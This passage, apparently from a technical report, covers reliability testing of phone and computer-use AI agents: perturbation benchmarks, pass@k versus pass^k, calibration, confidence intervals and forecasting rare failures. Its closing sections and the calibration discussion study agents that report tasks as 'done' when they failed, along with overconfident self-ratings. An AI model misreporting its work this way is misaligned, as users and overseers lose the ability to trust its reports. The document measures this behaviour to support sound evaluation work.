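| Action | Missed target | Shifts a tap by 20 to 50 pixels in each direction | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Action | Wrong gesture | Turns a tap into a long press, or reverses a swipe | 67.8% | 60.6% |
| Action | Wrong choice | Presses a different button or types different text | 69.5% | 66.1% |
| Round | Freeze | Ignores every command for up to a quarter of the step allowance | 63.1% | 63.6% |
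| Round | Lost place | Jumps to the home screen or the list of recent apps | 63.1% | 61.4% |
| Round | Loop | Presses "Back" at regular intervals | 61.9% | 62.3% |

The thinking and action traps imitate the agent's own mistakes. After a wrong-choice trap, for example, the agent's history still shows the button it meant to press. It can discover the error only by noticing that the next screen isn't the one it should have reached.

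### How much the traps cost

On average across the ten traps, each of the 16 models completed a smaller share of tasks than it did without traps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 74.2% to 66.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 72.9% to 63.6%. The open model GUI-Owl-7B had the largest drop, from 63.1% to 47.7%, and completed only 26.3% of tasks when the program moved it out of the app it was using.

People's score fell from 94.1% to 93.4%, a drop of 0.7 points. They faced only six of the traps, because the other four don't apply to a human tester. Claude averaged 65.8% on the same six, a drop of 8.4 points. The human testers had some advantages: all of them were trained, and two of the seven were co-authors. But people evidently find these traps easy, which supports the claim that the tasks remained solvable.

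When tasks contained traps, models that reason before acting lost about as much as plain versions of the same models. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost 6.1 points with reasoning and 5.8 without, and the 32-billion-parameter GUI-Owl-1.5 lost 7.1 and 5.8. In the two other pairs, the losses differed by only 0.1 point. Reasoning raised scores by similar amounts with and without traps, but didn't make the models more resistant to traps. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL completed 56.6% of trapped tasks with reasoning and 46.3% without.

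This is less encouraging than the result of Sinha and colleagues, who found that reasoning models added numbers equally well whether the models' earlier answers were right or wrong. The results may differ because a phone agent has to discover an error from a screenshot. Reasoning can even hurt performance here. In the loop trap, the reasoning version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fell from 62.7% to 36.9%, while the plain version fell only from 52.1% to 47.9%.

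Small differences in these results mean little, because one task is worth 0.4 points. Six of the 16 models scored slightly higher with at least one of the traps than with none. For example, the plain 8-billion-parameter GUI-Owl-1.5 went from 64.8% to 66.9% when part of the screen was hidden. Hiding part of the screen is unlikely to make a task easier, so the improvement was probably due to chance, and perhaps partly to the extra steps.

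The scores also can't serve as failure rates in real use, because every attempt that Gan and colleagues counted contained exactly one trap. When an attempt ended without one, they repeated it. This is an efficient way to study rare events, but it gives the failure rate on condition that the trap occurs. If q is the share of real tasks in which it occurs, then

failure rate in use = (1 − q) × failure rate without the trap + q × failure rate with it

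In AnTrap's tests, Claude failed 25.8% of tasks without a trap and 35.2% of tasks with an interruption. If interruptions affected one task in ten, its overall failure rate would be 26.7%, less than one percentage point above the rate without them. If they affected half of all tasks, it would be 30.5%. AnTrap doesn't report what share of tasks are interrupted in actual use, and its results don't cover tasks with two interruptions.

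For traps that imitate the agent's own errors, q depends on the agent. Poor recovery matters very little if a model misses its target in one task out of 500, but a lot if it misses in one out of three. AnTrap forces the same error on every model, so it measures how well a model recovers but not how often it would need to.

The models tested in AnTrap are also no longer the newest. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which suggests that current models complete more tasks in ordinary conditions. But OSWorld-Verified doesn't inject traps, so this score doesn't show how many points current models would lose to them. In AnTrap, stronger models didn't consistently lose fewer points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score without traps and lost 7.7 points, while MAI-UI-2B scored 33.5% without traps and lost 4.5 points.

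### What "Pass@3" does to the scores

Gan and colleagues say they score models with "Pass@3" but don't define it. The term normally means that a task counts as done if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Their results are consistent with this definition, because every score they report for the 16 models corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 236 (74.2% is 175 tasks), whereas an average over three attempts would often include thirds of a task. However, a single attempt per task would also give whole numbers, so the scores can't confirm which method they used.

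If pass@k has its usual meaning here, the scores overstate the agents' reliability. D'Oro and colleagues point out that pass@k was designed for writing code, where a programmer can run several candidate programs and keep one that works. A phone agent's failed attempt may already have sent a message or changed a booking, and the user can't go back and choose a better attempt.

A pass@3 of 74.2% could mean a success rate on single attempts of 36%, if every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent, or 74.2%, if each task always ends the same way. METR's repeated runs of software tasks mostly ended the same way, so the true figure is probably well above 36%.

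Pass@3 can also understate the damage that a trap does. If a trap lowers the success rate on single attempts from 90% to 60%, the pass@3 score falls only from 99.9% to 93.6%, so a loss of 30 points looks like one of about six. For a weak agent, pass@3 can instead exaggerate the damage. A fall from 20% to 10% on single attempts becomes a fall from 49% to 27%. Anyone comparing assistants should therefore ask for first-attempt results.

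### Training on traps

Gan and colleagues also tested whether practice helps. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, GUI-Owl-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, by trial and error on 600 tasks that did not overlap with the test. Each model attempted each task eight times, and the training made it more likely to repeat choices from attempts that did better than the average of the eight. If all eight succeeded or all eight failed, the model learned nothing from that task.

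The tests ran GUI-Owl-7B without traps, with one type of trap, and with all ten types mixed together.

| Test condition | Before training | Trained without traps | Trained on this trap only | Trained on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trap | 63.1% | 69.9% | 69.5% (average of ten models) | 69.1% |
| Interruption | 43.2% | 45.3% | 54.2% | 46.2% |
| Hidden content | 57.6% | 58.9% | 66.5% | 59.7% |
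| Outdated view | 40.7% | 41.9% | 45.8% | 42.4% |
| Missed target | 59.3% | 62.7% | 67.4% | 62.3% |
| Freeze | 42.4% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Lost place | 26.3% | 27.5% | 29.2% | 27.1% |
| Loop | 35.6% | 36.0% | 36.4% | 36.0% |

Ordinary training raised the score without traps by 6.8 points but the score under interruptions by only 2.1, so the gap widened from 20 points to 25. A company that trains and tests its agent on clean tasks could report steady progress while users with cluttered phones see much less improvement.

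Training with interruptions raised success under interruptions by 11 points and kept the improvement on ordinary tasks. Similarly, models in Zhao and colleagues' letter-puzzle experiments quickly learned a missing combination once it was in the training data. But the training and test interruptions came from the same software, so success might improve less with pop-ups of a very different design.

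The large gains came from separate models, each trained and tested on one type of trap. A phone maker would usually want one model that handles all ten types, but the model trained on all ten gained only 3 points under interruptions. It was trained on the same 600 tasks as the others, so each type of trap came up much less often in its training. More training might help, but Gan and colleagues did not test this.

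Training with traps made almost no difference to how the models handled loops. Gan and colleagues attribute this to models relying on the current screen when they should use what happened over several steps, and conclude that such training alone cannot fix the problem. Their evidence supports that conclusion only for two small models and this amount of training. Some agents can handle loops. The reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter GUI-Owl-1.5, a newer model in the same family as GUI-Owl-7B, scored 68.2% in the loop trap and 69.5% without any trap, though it is unclear why it did better than the small models.

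### Interruptions that change the route

In many tests an agent can dismiss an interruption by pressing "Close", but on real phones the choice often has consequences. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that simulates these consequences. For example, if a map app asks for access to the phone's location and the agent refuses, the app shuts down. If the agent agrees, the phone's settings open, and the agent has to turn on the permission and then find its way back to the app.

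D-GARA has 152 tasks in eight widely used apps, including Amazon, Facebook, Google Maps and the Chinese shopping app JD.com. A rule can trigger an interruption when certain words are on the screen, so that a location request appears on a page about driving rather than during a shopping order. All five models did worse with interruptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 80.3% to 68.4%, and AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a small model trained specifically to operate apps, fell from 59.9% to 27.0%.

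When an update notice offered both "Install Now" and "Close", models usually closed it. In the most useful experiment, Chen and colleagues left only the harder option, so the agent had to install the update and return to its task. Among tasks it could do without interruptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded on 96% when both buttons were available and 41% when only the harder one was. For AgentCPM-GUI, the figures were 82% and 9%. Judging by the percentages, the two conditions covered different numbers of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the differences are very large.

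An agent can also handle an interruption and still fail afterwards. In one case, an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. GPT-4o reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the term. Its history showed that the term had already been typed, but the crash had cleared the search box.

Chen and colleagues give each model a "robust success rate", the share of tasks completed without an interruption that the model also completes with one. Gemini's was 73.8%. This figure makes Gemini look more fragile than it is, because it also reflects ordinary variation between attempts. The published percentages imply that Gemini completed 122 tasks without interruptions, 104 with them, and 90 both ways, so it completed 14 tasks with an interruption that it had failed without one.

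Interruptions are unlikely to have made those 14 tasks easier, so the outcomes must vary from one attempt to the next. Chance probably also explains some of the 32 tasks that Gemini seemed to lose. An agent that succeeds at each task 80% of the time, and that interruptions don't affect, would have a robust success rate of 80%, not 100%. Running each task several times in both conditions would separate the effect of interruptions from chance.

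The mix of interruptions is another weak point. Network problems make up 43% of them, and low battery or overheating another 28%. Chen and colleagues say this mix reflects real use but give no data to support it. A different mix would change the overall scores, since some models handled certain types of interruption much better than others. Gemini and GPT-4o, for instance, dealt with every permission request.

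Chen and colleagues also tested agents without the screen description that Android provides, which normally gives them the exact positions of buttons. When Gemini had to find buttons by sight instead, its success rate fell from 80.3% to 45.3% before any interruption occurred. Newer models have probably improved at this, but a tester should still include some apps with poor screen descriptions.

### When the right response is to wait or ask

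Some obstacles shouldn't be bypassed. If a website requires a password or a captcha (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs), the agent may need to hand control to the user. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes "wait" and "ask a human" among the possible correct actions. Its 200 abnormal tasks cover seven kinds of problems, including login pages, captchas, slow loading, lost connections and buttons that do nothing.

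UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.6% of normal tasks and 4.7% of abnormal ones. When a login page appeared unexpectedly on one website, it chose to click on the site's name again, which would have led back to the login page. The three general-purpose models completed none of the abnormal tasks, but they also completed almost none of the normal ones because they were bad at locating buttons. Their results therefore show very little about how they handle abnormal conditions.

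GUI-Robust applies only indirectly to phones. It consists of stored screenshots from websites and Windows programs, and the agent has to match a recorded sequence of actions exactly. An agent that closes a pop-up with the "Back" button instead of the "X" may fail even if both would work. The screenshots also don't change when an agent makes a mistake, so the agent never has to recover from one. Scoring a request for help as correct is still worth copying in a test on a live phone.

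Ambiguous requests also need testing. Among the other recent phone benchmarks that Gan and colleagues discuss, AmbiBench tests ambiguous instructions, while MobileBench-OL and VenusBench-Mobile cover a limited range of disturbances. A tester can also build an ambiguous case. For the request "Send Sam the address for Saturday", the tester can set up one version of the phone with one contact named Sam and one event on Saturday, and another version with two of each. The agent should send the message in the first version and ask which Sam and which event the user means in the second. The tester needs to run both versions because an agent that always asks would pass the second but fail the first.

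### Choosing perturbations from a profile

Testers can use an operational profile to reduce a long list of possible disturbances to a manageable test. The following procedure combines the better features of these benchmarks.

1. **Find the frequencies.** For each condition in the profile, estimate the share of tasks in which it occurs. Include personal data, such as duplicate contacts, as well as pop-ups and network failures.
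2. **Write down the correct response.** The agent might have to close a notice, follow it through, wait, repeat lost work or ask the user. Decide this before seeing how the agent behaves.
3. **Make matched pairs.** Prepare each task with and without the disturbance and keep everything else the same. Vary the moment at which it occurs, because a crash after payment is a different problem from a crash before it.
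4. **Check that the agent can succeed.** Have a person complete the disturbed task on the test phone, or confirm that asking is the only sensible response. Make sure that the final check accepts every correct route and detects unwanted side effects.
5. **Run both versions several times.** Reset the phone before each run, change the task's details between runs, and count each run separately. Record whether the agent reported success, so that silent failures are visible.
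6. **Weight the results.** Multiply the increase in the failure rate by the share of tasks in which the disturbance occurs.

Suppose an agent fails 5% of undisturbed tasks. Permission requests occur in 6% of tasks and raise the failure rate on those tasks to 15%, which adds 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. Lost connections occur in only 2% of tasks but raise the failure rate on them to 45%, which adds 0.8 points. The developer should probably work on lost connections first, although users run into permission requests three times as often.

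Testers should choose disturbances by the harm they could cause as well as by how often they occur. A frozen screen during a bank transfer may be extremely rare, but it belongs in the test because an agent that presses "Send" again could pay twice. Testers should also keep some disturbances secret from the developers. GUI-Owl-7B's results show how much a model can improve on a disturbance it has practised, so a test made up entirely of familiar ones would overestimate how well the assistant handles new ones.

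## Turning test results into a failure rate

Averaging an assistant's successes and failures in testing gives its overall success rate, but two assistants with the same average can behave very differently when a user repeats a request. An average over a few hundred requests also gives very little information about rare requests.

### Two agents that score 80%

Two agents can each complete 80% of attempts in different ways. One always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A single run of a benchmark can't distinguish them, but repeated runs can.

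*τ-bench* (2024), which tests customer-service agents, introduced a stricter alternative to pass@k called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed rather than at least one. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k

and the benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
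| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

If the agent is erratic, someone who orders the same groceries every week has only a 33% chance of getting the right order five weeks in a row. With a steady agent, the user soon learns which requests work and does the rest by hand.

In practice the tester doesn't know p. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, there are ten pairs of runs, and six contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but that method overestimates pass^2 on average.

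Outcome consistency, the last row of the table, is the mean over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

The measure is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Because constant failure scores the same as constant success, the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

Outcome consistency also rises with accuracy. Even the most erratic agent scores at least 0.36 if it averages 80%, and at least 0.81 if it averages 95%. Testing with few runs inflates the score too. Over five runs, the most erratic agent averaging 80% would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because all five runs sometimes end the same way by luck.

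### How much real agents vary

Real agents fall between these two extremes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in the OSWorld desktop benchmark. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on about 36%, so the outcome varied on roughly two tasks in five.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of its attempts, and it succeeded in all three attempts on 61.2% of tasks (its pass^3). An agent with the same average that always passed or always failed a given task would have a pass^3 of 70.2%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, pass^3 would be 34.6%. Claude was much closer to the first case, which is consistent with METR's results on repeated software tasks.

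A model's overall pass rate can stay the same between runs even when its results on many individual tasks change. GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of the 278 tasks in both of the runs that *ComponentBench* (2026) reports, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time, with about 24 new successes and 24 new failures. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, one model's overall score barely changed over five runs. The model passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

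Part of the variation arises because language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at temperature zero a model always takes the most likely word. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that combining temperature zero with a fix for differences in how servers batch requests raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another. But it fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. All three still did considerably worse on pass^3 than on single attempts, so removing this randomness is not enough to make an agent dependable.

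Small differences in the screen also matter. When two of the three runs had cosmetic changes, Claude's average fell by only 2.7 points, but its pass^3 fell by 5.5. Clearer instructions had a larger effect. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to state the success criteria, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. They based the rewriting on the grading program, so part of the gain may come from telling the agent which of several reasonable results the program would accept. Phone users would rarely write such complete instructions.

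### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) measured consistency and several other kinds of reliability. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks.

GAIA has 165 questions that may require web browsing, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, an agent uses function calls to look up and change bookings for simulated airline customers, and a program checks the final state of the database. Neither benchmark involves a phone, though τ-bench's function calls resemble how an assistant uses a connected app.

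The team ran each task five times without changes, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. It then tested each model under other conditions:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o rewrote each request five times with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users type, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- **Faults.** Software made some tool calls fail, for example with a timeout or a server error.
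- **Formats.** Dates, field names and the layout of tool responses changed, but their meaning stayed the same.
- **Confidence.** After finishing a task, the agent rated its own chance of being right from 0 to 100.
- **Rule-breaking.** GPT-4o read the records of each attempt and looked for violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

The team combined the results into twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. An overall score averages the first three groups. It leaves out safety because an average could hide disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

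Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low even for the newest models. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of the study with 14 models, reports outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Readers later found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so that range may be out of date.

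Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways. Models that reason before acting were generally more reliable, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

Most models scored near the maximum when faced with faults and changed formats, but they differed much more in how well they handled rewording. On τ-bench, rewording cost most of the leading models very little accuracy, but several models did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does less damage on τ-bench because only a few actions are valid. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to a completely different web search. Phone requests range from "Set an alarm for seven", which leaves very little room for error, to open-ended ones like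 "find somewhere nice for Mum's birthday".

Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Financial mistakes such as wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation.

### Whether an agent knows when it will fail

Confidence ratings have two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate. If an agent reports 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and completes 70, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Discrimination is whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures. It can be measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is no better than chance.

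An agent can be well calibrated but have no discrimination. In the earlier example, 900 common requests succeed 97% of the time and 100 rare ones succeed half the time. An agent that reported 92.3% confidence on every request would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its ratings would be useless for spotting the rare failures. If it reported 97% on common requests and 50% on rare ones, its discrimination would rise from 50%, the level of chance, to 80%.

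Rabanser and colleagues combine both properties in the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In this example, the score would rise only from 0.929 to 0.949 despite the large improvement in discrimination. The overall reliability score uses the Brier score to measure predictability, so a buyer who wants warnings about rare failures should look up discrimination separately.

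Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On τ-bench, however, all the agents were overconfident, and only the newer Claude models improved, though modestly. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Even on τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance for deciding which results to trust. Only the ratings from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 helped somewhat. The ratings came after each task, which is too late to prevent a wrong booking. They came from asking the agent because ordinary users of these models can't inspect the internal probabilities.

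### Objections to the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately because current agents are far from perfect. They accept that a good enough model would also be reliable, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and is well calibrated if it always reports 100% confidence. But among imperfect agents with the same accuracy, one that always fails on the same tasks is easier to fix or restrict than one that fails unpredictably.

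The formula for outcome consistency supports both sides. At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so it is well worth measuring, but at 99.9% accuracy it can't be lower than 0.996. The Princeton researchers estimate in their blog post that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

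Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that varies its route may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. The researchers reply that users can ignore the measures that don't suit their purpose. Most phone tasks should have the same outcome every time, but the order of the taps hardly matters.

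The blog post also concedes that slow progress may still be fast enough. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The study covers two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and a language model judged whether agents broke rules. The agents ran at temperature zero, which may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. These limits matter more for the comparison between faults and wording than for the finding that agents often fail at tasks they have completed before, which other studies support.

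### Why faults look harmless here and harmful on phones

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) added 24 types of disturbance to AndroidWorld's phone tasks, and eight open models lost between 13 and 36 percentage points. Gan and colleagues also found losses under disturbances for every model. These tests differ from the Princeton test in several ways, which may explain why their results seem to contradict it.

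The Princeton faults were milder than they sound. The software triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but according to the published code, it then retried the call itself before the agent saw anything. The three retries succeeded with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that returned an error to the agent was therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

At that rate, about four in five tasks with ten calls would have no visible fault. A score near the maximum shows that agents cope with occasional errors, but not that they would cope if a fifth of their calls failed.

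The changes in format were also easier to handle than changes to a screen. A language model can still read a tool's response that calls a field "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number", and when the agent used a renamed input, the test software translated it back to the original name. Larger text on a phone moves the buttons, so an agent that has learned their usual positions may miss them. Liu and colleagues found that changes to the display, such as font size, theme and orientation, caused the largest and most uniform losses. Agents often tapped where the button would have been in the normal layout, then tapped the same place again after missing.

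Delayed or dropped actions did the least damage on phones, which agrees with Princeton's results. Agents naturally repeat an action when nothing happens, so they handle faults that go away after a retry fairly easily, but a changed layout is still there on the next attempt.

Interruptions lowered completion rates by between about 2 points for one model and almost 30 for another. The model that lost about 2 points completed only 43% of tasks even without interruptions, so its score had less room to fall. Some agents closed a pop-up and continued, while others treated it as part of the task.

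Liu and colleagues also tested different models from Rabanser and colleagues, using open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters rather than leading commercial ones. Model strength probably explains only part of the difference in results, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse in Gan and colleagues' tests. For a device agent, the Princeton faults are a reasonable guide to function calls with brief network problems, but a poor guide to screen control.

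### How precise a small test is

If a tester runs 300 requests chosen at random and 23 fail, the observed failure rate is 7.7%. Another 300 requests would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The method for calculating it produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. A common approximation for an observed failure rate f in n independent trials is

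f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n)

Wilson's interval, a refinement of this formula, works better for small samples and for rates near zero. It gives 5.2% to 11.2% for the 300 requests. The intervals below are also Wilson intervals.

The result for rare requests is much less precise. In the 900/100 example, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 rare requests. If 15 of them fail, the true failure rate for rare requests could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. If a new version of the assistant reduced that rate from 50% to 40%, the improvement would probably go unnoticed.

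Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a tester runs 60 tasks five times each. For an erratic agent, this gives 300 independent results. For a steady agent, the last four runs of each task add nothing, and the test has only 60. In general, m runs of each of T tasks are worth about

mT / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent results, where r is the correlation between runs of the same task, which is 0 for the erratic agent and 1 for the steady one. If r is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth 100. Repeated runs are necessary for measuring consistency, but a tester who wants to know the average failure rate should usually spend the effort on new tasks.

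The Princeton results on τ-bench come from 26 tasks with five runs each. An agent that scored 80% on them would have a confidence interval of 72% to 86% if all 130 runs were independent, and 61% to 91% if all five runs of a task always had the same result. Either range applies to other tasks of the same kind, and both are wide enough to cover many of the differences between models.

### Testing rare requests separately

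Sampling common and rare requests as separate strata lets a tester learn more about the rare ones. If the 300 test requests are split evenly between the two strata, and 3% of the common requests and 50% of the rare ones fail, the raw failure rate is 26.5%. Weighting each stratum's rate by its share of real use (0.9 for common requests, 0.1 for rare ones) gives the correct rate of 7.7%.

The table compares four ways to divide 300 test requests, using the same failure rates.

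| Common requests | Rare requests | Margin for the overall failure rate | 95% interval for the tail failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 30 | ±2.6 points | 33% to 67% |
| 226 | 74 | ±2.3 points | 39% to 61% |
| 150 | 150 | ±2.6 points | 42% to 58% |
| 0 | 300 | No estimate | 44% to 56% |

An even split estimates the overall rate about as precisely as a proportional one, and it more than halves the width of the interval for the tail. The second row gives the most precise overall rate. It follows a standard rule called Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum a number of tests proportional to

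share of use × √(f(1 − f))

The rare stratum makes up a small share of inputs, but its results vary so much that the tester should give it about a quarter of the tests. To apply the rule, the tester needs a rough estimate of the failure rates, which a small pilot test can provide.

These margins hold only if the tester knows the shares exactly and can produce typical examples of rare requests. Both conditions are doubtful for a new assistant. Tests also don't cover the kinds of request that nobody has seen yet. In the earlier example of a log, 18% of new requests would be of unseen kinds. Suppose the assistant fails on 7.7% of requests of the seen kinds. Its overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 6.3%, if it never failed on unseen kinds, to 24.3%, if it always did. More tests of familiar requests would not narrow that range.

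### When a test finds no failures

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an assistant completes n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

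The limit applies only to the mix of requests in the test. If an assistant completes 300 random requests without failing and only 30 of them are rare, the tester knows that its overall failure rate is below 1%, but its failure rate on rare requests could still be almost 10%.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving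 alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

Device agents are easier to test than cars because emulators can run in parallel. Running 30,000 three-minute attempts takes 1,500 hours on one emulator, but only 15 hours on 100. However, the emulated phones may lack the logins, payment apps and cluttered mailboxes that cause failures in real use. Old results also may not apply to a new version of the model. Showing directly that an agent makes an error such as paying a stranger at most once in a million attempts would take three million realistic attempts without a single case.

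### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A tester may be able to estimate the risk of very rare failures from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for harmful answers from chatbots. Each question has an underlying probability of producing a harmful answer, which the researchers call its elicitation probability. This may be 0.1% for one question and 1% for another, even if neither produces the answer when asked once.

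The method looks at how this probability rises among the riskiest questions. Let Q(n) be the level that only one question in n exceeds. According to a branch of statistics that deals with extremes, for large n it should often follow

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

where C and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten riskiest questions in the test.

Suppose that one question in 100 has a probability of failure above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. If Q is this threshold, −ln Q falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −ln Q by two-thirds again, one question in 10,000 will have a probability above 4.6%, and one in 100,000 above 12.9%. A test of 1,000 questions could therefore help predict a serious risk that would appear only at a much larger scale.

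The researchers tested the forecasting method with questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions did worse, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

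A factor of ten is still a large error. A forecast of 1% would count as within range even if the true value were 0.1% or 10%. The forecast also depends on only ten questions, so a slightly different test set can change it considerably.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and always drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, so they did not study what happens when use changes. For an assistant, an app redesign or a new group of users could suddenly make the forecast wrong. The method would also miss a separate cause of failure that produces no near misses in the tests. For example, if an old version of one bank's app makes every transfer fail, tests on phones with the current version will show no sign of the problem.

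Testing time is another obstacle. Jones and colleagues could usually read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. A phone task has many steps and many ways to fail, so a tester would have to estimate its failure probability by running it repeatedly. Running 1,000 tasks 500 times each, at three minutes per attempt, takes 25,000 hours of emulator time. The tester could reduce that time by stopping early on tasks that clearly aren't among the riskiest.

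In any product with many users, the total risk can be high even if no single request is risky. If 100,000 requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a wrong payment, the chance of at least one wrong payment is 9.5%.

### When the grading is wrong

All these calculations assume that the tester knows which attempts succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses corrected versions of the airline and retail tasks.

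Without the flawed tasks, agents' accuracy rose considerably, and their calibration improved even more. An agent that does a task correctly and reports 95% confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on testing, recommends an explicit warning that grading errors can distort reliability measures more than they distort accuracy.

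Grading errors matter more as agents improve. Suppose an agent truly fails 1% of the time, and the grader catches every failure but also marks 2% of successes as failures. The test will show a failure rate of about 3%, and two-thirds of the recorded failures will be the grader's mistakes. If the tester knows the grader's error rates, a correction is possible:

true failure rate = (observed rate − b) / (1 − a − b)

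where a is the share of failures that the grader passes and b is the share of successes that it fails. With an observed rate of 7.7%, a = 10% and b = 2%, the true rate is 6.5%.

To estimate these error rates, a person has to check some of the grading. When failures are few, the tester can review all of them, which also shows what went wrong. There are too many passes to review them all, so the tester checks a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen passes contain no hidden failures, then by the rule of three, at most about 1% of all passes are likely to be wrong.

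### Counting silent failures

To count silent failures, testers need to record both what the agent reported and what actually happened in each attempt. They can then calculate the share of all attempts that fail silently and the share of "done" messages that are false. The second rate matters more to a user who has just received a "done" message.

The table adds invented numbers of silent failures to the 900/100 example.

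| | Common requests | Rare requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 27 | 50 | 77 |
| Failures reported as done | 12 | 35 | 47 |
| All attempts reported as done | 885 | 85 | 970 |
| Share of "done" reports that are false | 1.4% | 41% | 4.8% |

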